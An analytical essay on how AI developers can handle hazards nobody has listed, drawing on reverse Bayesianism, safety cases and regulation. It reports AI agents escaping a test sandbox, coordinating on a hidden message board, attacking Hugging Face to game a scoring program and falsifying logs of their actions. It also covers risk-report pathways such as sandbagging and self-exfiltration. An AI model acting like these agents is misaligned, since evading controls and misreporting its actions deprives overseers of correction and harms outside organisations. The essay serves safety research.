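Anthropic did something similar in July 2026, reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three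 months. The incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, but this rate is a rough guide at best, because a wrongly configured test environment had left the internet connected, and other environments may not have that fault.

### Why Bayes' theorem cannot add a possibility

Bayes' theorem redistributes probability among the events listed in an event space, and Cromwell's rule keeps only those listed events from being assigned zero probability. The developers had not listed the clash, so no evidence could raise its probability. A program with the same list would have attributed the lost newsletters to the causes on it, just as the students with a shortened fault tree put more of the blame on the battery.

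Lee and colleagues try to avoid the problem by putting unknown states on the list with a probability of zero. But Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the usual models of knowledge cannot represent unawareness if it has three properties:

- Someone who is unaware of a possibility doesn't know that it is true, and doesn't know that they don't know.
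- Nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular possibility, since they would have to think of it first.
- Someone who is unaware of a possibility is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The proof starts with a developer who has never thought of the clash, a fact we can call U. The third property implies that the developer is also unaware of U, and the first then implies that they don't know that they don't know U. But the second property implies that nobody in that position can ever know U, so "the developer doesn't know U" is true in every state of the model. In standard models, people know whatever is true in every state, so the developer does know that they don't know U, which contradicts the earlier step.

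Nobody in such a model can therefore be unaware of anything. Weakening the assumption that people know whatever is always true allows them to be unaware of something, but only if they know nothing at all. To model the developers realistically, economists have to give them a shorter list of possibilities than the one in the model, and a separate rule for what happens when the list grows.

### Reverse Bayesianism

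Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013) for revising probabilities when someone discovers a new possibility. The probabilities of the old possibilities shrink, but the ratios between them stay the same.

Before the engineer's discovery, suppose the developers thought there was a 90% chance that an employee had deleted the newsletters and a 10% chance that one agent had deleted them by mistake. They now give the clash a probability of 0.02. The other 0.98 is shared out as before:

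| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An employee deleted the folder | 0.90 | 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882 |
| One agent deleted it by mistake | 0.10 | 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098 |
| Two agents clashed | not listed | 0.02 |

An employee is still nine times as likely as a single agent to be responsible. The rule's name comes from its relation to ordinary updating, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest. If the developers later ruled out a clash, they would divide 0.882 and 0.098 by 0.98 and return to 0.90 and 0.10.

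Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. Roughly, if someone would rather bet on an employee than on a single agent, hearing of a third explanation gives them no reason to switch. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. The developers could have given the clash 0.0002 or 0.2 and still followed the rule. For a safety decision, that number usually matters more than the ratio between the old explanations, and in the example the developers would have to get it from the logs.

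Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that discovering a new possibility can be a reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying they would be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because the visit could now have an innocent explanation.

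In the office agent example, suppose the developers had thought a single agent unlikely to be at fault because it always checks for a second copy before deleting anything. They learn from the clash that this check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Other causes, such as a slow backup, could also make it out of date, so they should now suspect the single agent more. Reasonable new probabilities might be 0.70 for an employee, 0.28 for one agent and 0.02 for a clash, which reduces the ratio of employee to single agent from 9 to 2.5.

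A defender of the rule could reply that the developers became aware of the clash and, at the same time, learned that the check is unreliable. Reverse Bayesianism would apply to the first change and ordinary updating to the second. This works in theory, but the two steps are hard to separate in practice because nobody can think the clash through without noticing the weakness in the check. It seems safer for developers to treat the old ratios as a starting point and ask which of them relied on an assumption that the discovery has refuted.

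### The role of a catch-all

Developers who suspect that their list is incomplete can include "something else" from the start. The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended such a catch-all for scientific theories in 1970. Suppose the developers had begun with probabilities of 0.88 for an employee, 0.10 for one agent and 0.02 for something else. When they discovered the clash, they could move 0.015 to it from the catch-all, leaving 0.005 there and the other entries unchanged.

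The catch-all also has to be given enough probability, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people give it too little. Applying Bayes' theorem also requires an estimate of how probable the evidence is under each entry. The developers can estimate how often an employee's mistake would leave a certain trace in the logs, but nobody can say how often "something else" would. If the trace is improbable under every named explanation, they can still take this as a hint that the list is incomplete.

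In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher of science John Earman pointed out a third difficulty. If each new theory takes its probability from the catch-all, later theories start with less and less. In the office example, if every discovery takes half of what remains of the 0.02, the tenth gets only about 1 in 50,000. But developers who have had ten surprises should expect another more than developers who have had none. They ought to raise the catch-all's probability after each surprise, and could use something like the Good–Turing estimate to decide by how much. They would then have to lower the probabilities of the named entries to make room.

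### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tests these ideas. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see what they were capable of. It relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

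The agents did both things the sandboxes should have prevented. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

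OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research examine the agents' logs. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never took part.

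The agents could already produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

### Assumptions and early warnings

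OpenAI writes in its technical report that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". The risks it names include unauthorised traffic to the internet, connections to forbidden sites and poor records of what a model did online. OpenAI had therefore considered that an agent might reach the internet, but the risks it names do not include agents in separate tests working together.

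OpenAI also seems to have assumed that an agent with an impossible task would fail and stop. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from those 198. Instead of giving up, agents kept looking for other routes, and OpenAI had given some of them very large amounts of computation.

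Both assumptions had already failed before July. OpenAI's two accounts give these dates:

| 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training left notes for one another on a shared internal service | None mentioned |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission; an internal team saw this and the message board | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know of the board or grasp its importance |
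| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using the board during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known route and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board and reached the internet again | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July |

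OpenAI's response in early July shows how much the description of a new possibility matters. OpenAI had learned that agents could take over this service by one route, and it closed that route. If it had described the event as "agents in separate tests are cooperating", the repair would have had to stop them from exchanging messages by any route. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect, but the agents had another one within days.

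*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. It connected the attack to its own agents three days later.

Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it searched its existing records with improved monitoring tools. It found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

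### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, has studied the risks of advanced AI for years and began the inquiry after OpenAI admitted its role. Cotra still got five important things wrong, including the scale. Cotra expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or perhaps several copies working under one original agent. Cotra also thought that reports of agents leaving notes might be a misunderstanding, and that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

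The other two surprises were in the agents' behavior. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the group. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records the investigators examined. They were trying to fool the scoring program, but a human investigator would read the same records.

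So an expert can know that an event happened and still leave out most of what matters about it. Cotra's list by then included "OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face", but not "hundreds of agents organised themselves to do it". Learning this also changed the relative probability of explanations Cotra already had, as Steele and Stefánsson would expect. An agent working alone might well hack the site to steal answers, but a large group that already had the answers and was sharing them needed some other motive.

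### Three readings

People disagree about what the attack shows about OpenAI. The company calls it a "warning shot", and Cotra agrees. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a different view among cybersecurity practitioners and accepts much of it. California takes a third view in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, with which it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

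| Reading | Main claim | What it implies about July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot | Capable agents can now get around technical controls and cooperate in ways no human directed | The danger was largely new, and all developers should prepare for worse |
| A lapse in known security practice | OpenAI did not take adequate precautions, although suitable ones existed | The agents' abilities mattered less than the missing precautions |
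| A foreseeable result | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight | OpenAI should have expected an attack of this kind |

The first two are compatible, since a lapse can reveal a new danger. Kapoor and Narayanan think that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem that will become harder as the agents improve. OpenAI partly agrees. Its technical report says that the safeguards it uses for released products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

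The third is harder to read as a warning shot, because a warning tells people something they did not know, and OpenAI had been receiving similar warnings since May. Fortune (2026) notes that AI safety researchers had also been giving warnings for years. IST ran exercises in April and June 2025 about an AI company losing control of a system, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

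*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak defence against the charge that the problem was foreseeable, since a problem common to the whole industry should be easier to foresee. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if the other companies had also been surprised, and there is some evidence that they were, since Anthropic found its own incidents only when it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure.

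### Judging with hindsight

All three readings date from after the attack, when it is hard to judge what people could have known beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the fault-tree experiment, demonstrated this difficulty in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. He did not tell one group how the war had ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different outcome had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been.

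People who had not read an outcome gave a British victory a probability of about a third on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it well over half. Reading any of the other outcomes also made that outcome seem more likely, even though only one group could have read the true one. Reading an outcome also changed which facts in the account people considered relevant.

In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or to predict the answers of others who did not know it. Their estimates were still too high. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth described a related error. They asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their estimates. For things they believed had happened, students tended to remember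 giving higher probabilities than they really had.

This is a reason to discount the California complaint's phrase "entirely foreseeable" and the title of IST's article, though IST can at least point to exercises it ran a year earlier. But it doesn't justify dismissing every claim that someone should have known. The best evidence is what people recorded before the outcome, which includes OpenAI's own records from May to early July.

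Staff may have received many alarms like the one on 27 June that led to nothing, so it is hard to judge in hindsight whether they should have stopped the test. If, for example, 200 alarms a month looked like this one and only one in 1,000 came before a serious incident, continuing would have been a defensible choice on any single alarm. OpenAI has not published the actual figures. The complaint claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but that total is not enough to judge the decision without knowing how many of those cases OpenAI knew about before July.

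Seeing the discovery of 5 July as a warning depends much less on hindsight. OpenAI's staff knew that day that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken control of an internal service, and they thought it serious enough to shut the service down. Two days later the same kind of test was running again. Someone who didn't know what followed could reasonably have said that the agents might break out again and damage something outside OpenAI.

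Whether the attack was foreseeable also depends on how specifically one describes it, as with the Covid-19 pandemic. To decide to pause the tests, OpenAI needed to foresee only that agents might escape and attack someone's computers. It could have foreseen that much by early July, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face to study a scoring program that did not work the way they thought. The case for California's reading is therefore strong, though "entirely" goes too far. The complaint's factual claims are still allegations, and what the law requires of a company that could foresee a harm is a separate question.

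In Aven's terms, cooperation between the agents was an unknown known for the leaders who handled the July incident, because another team had seen it in May. The on-call staff in June came closer to dismissing an event, because they knew about the message board and let the test continue. Neither group faced an unknown unknown. The attack was also not severe enough to be a black swan in Jin and Lee's sense, since OpenAI says no customer data were affected and IST rates the incident at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5.

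Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, rather than after release, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their admission is unusual evidence about what outsiders expected. It deserves more weight than a claim to have seen the attack coming, because people with hindsight bias tend to remember having been right.

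### Limits

Understanding a danger changes people's estimate of its probability but doesn't by itself make the danger less frequent. Before the engineer examined the logs, the office agent's developers gave the clash no probability. Afterwards they estimated that the disaster would happen once in 10 million tasks, which had always been the true rate. The rate falls only when they act, for instance by making the agent ask an employee before it deletes a file.

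Delay can even make such events more frequent. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded agents for probing parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and thinks this may have made the main model more likely to do the same in July. That model had also been in training while the first message board existed. The earlier incidents were a warning, but they may also have helped cause what happened in July.

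The word "rare" can also mislead a company once it has measured an event. If Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500 applied to a million further test runs, about 43 of them would involve unauthorised access to somebody's systems. The clash between office agents destroys a file in one task in 250,000, but with 10 million tasks a month it destroys 40 files a month.

Learning from events works best when small ones come first. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. Cotra is less reassured, because the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program and made little effort to deceive people. A later group that tried to deceive people might not give such a clear warning before it caused irreversible harm.

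The office agent's developers were lucky in this respect. On average, 39 clashes destroy something replaceable for each one that destroys the records, so the developers would usually have several chances to find the cause. But there was a 1 in 40 chance that the first clash would destroy the records instead of the newsletters, and the engineer would then have found the same fault only after the company had lost $50 million.

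## What a safety case can claim about hazards nobody has listed

Now that the office agent's developers understand the clash between agents, they can fix it. They may then want to let the agent act without asking, but they would first have to persuade a customer or a regulator that this is safe. Companies in nuclear power, rail and defence do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

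### A safety case for the office agent

The developers have to support the claim that the agent destroys irreplaceable records less than once in 500 million tasks, because acting without asking is worthwhile only below that rate. Suppose they know of three ways this could happen and allow each a rate of once in 2 billion tasks.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Clashes between agents destroy records at most once in 2 billion tasks | 30,000 staged clashes without a lost file |
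| Moves to a new server do so at most once in 2 billion tasks | 60,000 tasks staged during moves without a loss |
| A single agent relying on an outdated check does so at most once in 2 billion tasks | 15,000 staged outdated checks without a lost file |
| All other hazards together do so at most once in 2 billion tasks | A two-day workshop and a search of old incident reports |

Two agents check the same file in one task in 5,000, and one lost file in 40 belongs to irreplaceable records. If at most one clash in 10,000 loses a file, then at most 1 task in 2 billion loses irreplaceable records. By the rule of three, 30,000 staged clashes with no lost file support the limit of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The developers should be less confident that all three measured rates are right, because three separate 5% doubts can add up to 15%.

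The evidence for the claim about other hazards is much weaker. The staged trials show how the agent behaves, but the workshop shows only that a group of people couldn't think of any other hazards. If the workshop had taken place before the newsletters disappeared, the group would probably have left out the clash. The agent would then have destroyed records about 50 times as often as the safety case allowed, even if the developers had been right about every hazard on their list.

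### Defeaters and residual doubt

Developers often argue that a system is safe because every listed hazard is under control, without stating that the list is complete. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a method of building safety cases that makes this omission harder. It uses "natural language deductivism", which means that the premises of each step, if true, must guarantee its conclusion. "We have controlled every listed hazard" doesn't guarantee "the agent is safe", so the developers have to write down the missing premise about unlisted hazards, which critics can then challenge.

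The method also includes a systematic search for defeaters, which are specific reasons a step in the case might fail. A critic of the office agent's safety case might point out that everyone at the workshop had helped to build the agent, or that customers can connect tools the developers have never seen. The developers can investigate each objection and then extend their list, restrict the agent's use or explain why the objection is wrong.

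The objection that there may be a hazard nobody has thought of gives developers nothing specific to investigate, and no amount of searching can refute it. They can only record it as a residual doubt, accept it openly and try to estimate its size.

The number of unlisted hazards can be estimated the way ecologists count fish, by marking some and seeing how many in a second catch are marked. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards and another lists 15, 10 of which are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 15 may be about half of all hazards, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams listed 25 different hazards, so about five would be missing.

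The estimate is too low if the teams have the same blind spots. Two teams with the same training might produce identical lists of 20 hazards, and the estimated number of missing hazards would then be zero. The method also doesn't measure how often hazards occur or how much harm they do, so five missing hazards could all be harmless or could include the clash.

### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Carmakers have a standard for handling this kind of doubt. ISO 21448 covers cars that cause harm although nothing in them has broken, for instance because a camera takes a white lorry for bright sky. ISO (2022) calls the aim "safety of the intended functionality" and defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a car's specification or performance. According to Ansys, a company that sells simulation software, engineers using the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they are known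 or unknown, and safe or unsafe. Waymo's cars before the San Francisco power cut could have provided these examples, if nobody there had considered a city-wide blackout:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | One dark traffic light | Fog too thick for the sensors |
| Unknown | An odd parade float that the car would pass without trouble | Hundreds of cars asking a few human helpers for advice at once |

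Engineers look for unknown unsafe scenarios, then change the car or restrict where it drives until those scenarios are safe. They cannot show that none remain, and ISO doesn't require them to. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the vehicle-testing standards group ASAM, explains that they must show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones is "sufficiently low". For the unknown scenarios, ISO requires two documents, one with validation test results and one evaluating the remaining risk.

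A company can make a claim about the rate of unlisted hazards, rather than the completeness of its list, and test that claim by driving. If its fleet covers a million miles on a random sample of its future routes and meets no new unsafe scenario, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the rate of such scenarios is below three per million miles. Meeting even one would count against that claim, whereas a claim that a hazard workshop was thorough is hard to contradict before an accident.

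Like the missing mass, this rate doesn't separate minor surprises from terrible ones. The approach also suits cars better than AI agents, because a car does one job on roads that change slowly, while a customer can change the office agent's job in an afternoon by connecting a new tool.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Good reasons to trust a design can reduce the testing it needs, but ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and an expert would have to invent most of them. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The expert states only one or two beliefs, and the method calculates the most pessimistic answer that any set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs would give.

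In a 2011 article, Bishop, Littlewood and others discuss an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. It seems cautious for the expert to conclude that the rate is certainly below 1 in 1,000. But the expert hasn't said anything about the other 1%, and in the worst case it belongs to a system that fails every time. The probability that the next use fails is then:

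0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The worst case consistent with the expert's belief is 1 in 100, ten times worse than the apparently cautious figure. Even a few uses without a failure lower it sharply, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. It falls to about 1 in 2,800 after 10 such uses and about 1 in 73,000 after 1,000.

The worst case depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) stresses that a set of beliefs can be conservative for one claim and not for another. The office agent's developers want to be confident that its failure rate is no higher than b, so they need a different calculation. They can start from what *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calls confidence in satisfying an engineering goal. Write θ for their confidence, before testing,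 that the rate is no higher than a stricter goal, ε. The worst case puts that probability exactly at ε and the rest just above b. If the tests are independent, then after n clean tests their confidence that the rate is at most b should be at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the developers designed the agent to fail at most once in 5 billion tasks and want to be 95% confident of at most one failure in 500 million. The number of clean tests they need depends heavily on what they believed at the start:

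| Confidence in the design goal before testing | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 94% | 107 million |
| 90% | 415 million |
| 80% | 866 million |
| 50% | 1.6 billion |
| 0% | No number is enough |

For comparison, the rule of three requires 1.5 billion tests without a failure. Developers who start with 90% confidence need less than a third as many, but their original 10,000 tests would raise that confidence only to 90.0002%.

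They also have to justify the 90%. They would probably base it on their safety case, including its claim about unlisted hazards. If they think there is a 15% chance of an unlisted hazard serious enough to break the design goal, they can't start at 90%.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to an assessor who thinks that test results may be correlated. Imagine one agent that fails once in 10 million tasks on average, with independent failures, so it has about a 5% chance of passing 30 million tests. A second agent has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it fail every test, and otherwise passes them all. A clean run is about 20 times as likely from the second agent. If failures may be clustered, a long clean run can therefore be evidence of clustering as well as of safety.

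### Anthropic's eight pathways

Safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, are much newer than those for software in power stations. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. The paper finds no standard guidelines for how developers should judge their confidence in such a case, and reports "very significant difficulties" in putting credible numbers on it. It recommends bringing in "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company to look for defeaters. This is sensible, since the office agent's workshop failed partly because the developers were looking for gaps in their own thinking.

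Anthropic has published several documents that resemble safety cases. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the pilot, a 60-page report on Claude Opus 4 that took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The pilot analysed nine "representative" pathways to catastrophe. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic assessed eight pathways and added a catch-all entry, "Other pathways".

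Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly put less effort into safety research, poison its successors' training data, copy itself to outside computers or undermine decisions in a government. The report's argument has eight claims, most of them about whether such misalignment exists and whether Anthropic would catch it in time. Claim 7 is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Without it, the other claims would cover only the dangers on the list, so it corresponds to the last row of the office agent's table.

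In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7. He considers the list of eight dangers useful and necessary, but doesn't think that ruling them out rules out the rest. He argues that the eight could stand for unlisted dangers only if they were a "held out test set", meaning that Anthropic had not prepared for them specifically. If it had, it is likely to handle those eight better than others.

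Anthropic could ask outsiders to invent new pathways to catastrophe and check whether its existing safeguards would stop them. If the safeguards stopped all of 20 such pathways, Anthropic could claim with 95% confidence that they would fail against no more than about 14% of the pathways these outsiders might invent. This modest claim wouldn't cover dangers that the outsiders also fail to imagine, but it would be evidence about hazards that aren't on Anthropic's list.

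Another part of the August report gives an example of an unlisted hazard. Anthropic has filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the company's reviewers had no alerts to check.

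Anthropic later had a model search the old conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic had published the February report while the gap was open, and now admits that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Someone had created the setting, so the gap was probably an unknown known in Aven's terms.

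Anthropic wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. Developers who use a catch-all should do the same after a surprise. But the company's misalignment argument still includes the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, and a team that missed a whole set of platforms in one area of risk may have missed something comparable in another.

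### METR's reviews

In October 2026 METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but state that they changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes the review in a heading as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

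Reviewers can accept a conclusion while doubting the argument for it. They may think, for instance, that current models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, regardless of how good the list of pathways is. But such agreement gives little support to the method, which Anthropic will need when its models are more capable. Reviewers who see only the report can also question its contents more easily than they can discover what it omits, such as a neglected platform or a disabled filter.

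METR had much more access when it reviewed another section, on AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data and allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different subjects, so they don't prove that access made the difference.

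Outside review can also lead a company to improve its safety case before finalizing it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 March it received a revised version, which it expected the public report to resemble.

### Risks outside the companies' categories

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It also promised a continual process for identifying new categories of catastrophic risk, which it described as "seeking out unknown-unknowns".

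The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides risks into tracked categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, and research categories, which OpenAI studies without applying the same rules. To become a tracked category, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either sudden or irreversible. Requiring measurability makes sense because nobody can set a threshold for something they can't measure, but it also means that a danger nobody has described gets no threshold until someone discovers it.

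Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also works from a list of areas, such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company defines "critical capability levels" for these areas and adds new ones as it learns of new dangers. Anthropic has moved further from fixed thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, with a candid picture of the overall risk. The company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive external reviews that the public can read. A trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of a report, but had not requested one for the August report.

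A periodic report on overall risk can include an unexpected hazard as soon as someone finds it, while a threshold system may not cover it. But with a periodic report, the company has to judge what the discovery means without a rule agreed in advance. Under either approach, a listed category can contain an unlisted route to harm. For example, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity as a dangerous capability and was measuring it when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

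### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

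- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The definition therefore excludes unforeseeable risks and many foreseeable ones. If copies of the office agent accidentally destroyed the records of 30 companies in one incident, at $50 million each, the damage would be $1.5 billion. The incident would probably still not count, because accidental destruction is not theft and the agent would not have evaded anyone's control.

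The law comes closer to covering surprises after they have happened. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year, and can then add what they have learned.

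The EU's AI Act also treats risks differently before and after release. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, then monitor the system in use and evaluate other risks that appear in the data. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, so an effect that nobody foresaw qualifies once it occurs. The provider then has to address it and report serious incidents.

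Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules for these models. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the code includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A duty to search is probably as close as a law can come to covering unforeseen risks, since a regulator can check whether a company searched but can't punish it for missing something that no reasonable search would have found.

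Liability law can go further, because it can make a company pay even if nobody proves the company should have foreseen the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But producers can generally escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which is close to the definition of an unknown unknown. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The directive also doesn't cover damage to data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't help the office agent's customers.

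### Should developers work from a list?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the best approach to AI safety is to identify specific risks and address each one. They think many people in AI safety assume an endless list of risks and therefore treat rogue agents as inherently catastrophic. In Kapoor and Narayanan's view, recent incidents show that autonomous cyberattacks are an urgent risk, and developers and governments should invest in defences against these and other dangers, such as biological weapons and military AI.

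There are strong practical reasons to focus on specific hazards. A hospital can test a defence against cyberattacks, and a government can compare its cost with that of a vaccine programme, but neither can do much with advice to prepare for anything. An endless list of hazards can also justify any conclusion, because evidence that one danger is under control never reduces the total risk by much.

The other side can point out that the lists have often been wrong. No required test covered GPT-4o's sycophancy, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves had underrated the risks during development. Mowshowitz worries that a company that picks out a few threat models will neglect the others. He notes that Anthropic's misalignment section covers intentional harm and sets aside honest mistakes. Yet in his reading, most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack was incidental damage by agents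 pursuing something else.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the list is of causes or harms. There may be thousands of ways for an AI system to go wrong, but far fewer ways for it to kill large numbers of people. If most of those involve hacking, pathogens or weapons, a short list of harms could be nearly complete even though a list of causes never will be. For example, a hospital that secures its computers is better protected against an agent that attacks them, whether the agent does so to steal money, to fool a scoring program or for a reason nobody has imagined.

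Such a list can still leave something out. Flattery that encourages a distressed person's delusions involves no hacking, pathogen or weapon, and neither would a million office agents all making the same mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan's approach is still reasonable, because a company can use an incomplete list of harms to decide where to spend money, and the spending is useful even if the list omits an important pathway. But Anthropic uses Claim 7 to argue that the risk from everything not on its list is low, and that argument fails if an important pathway is missing.

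## Safeguards that do not depend on naming the hazard

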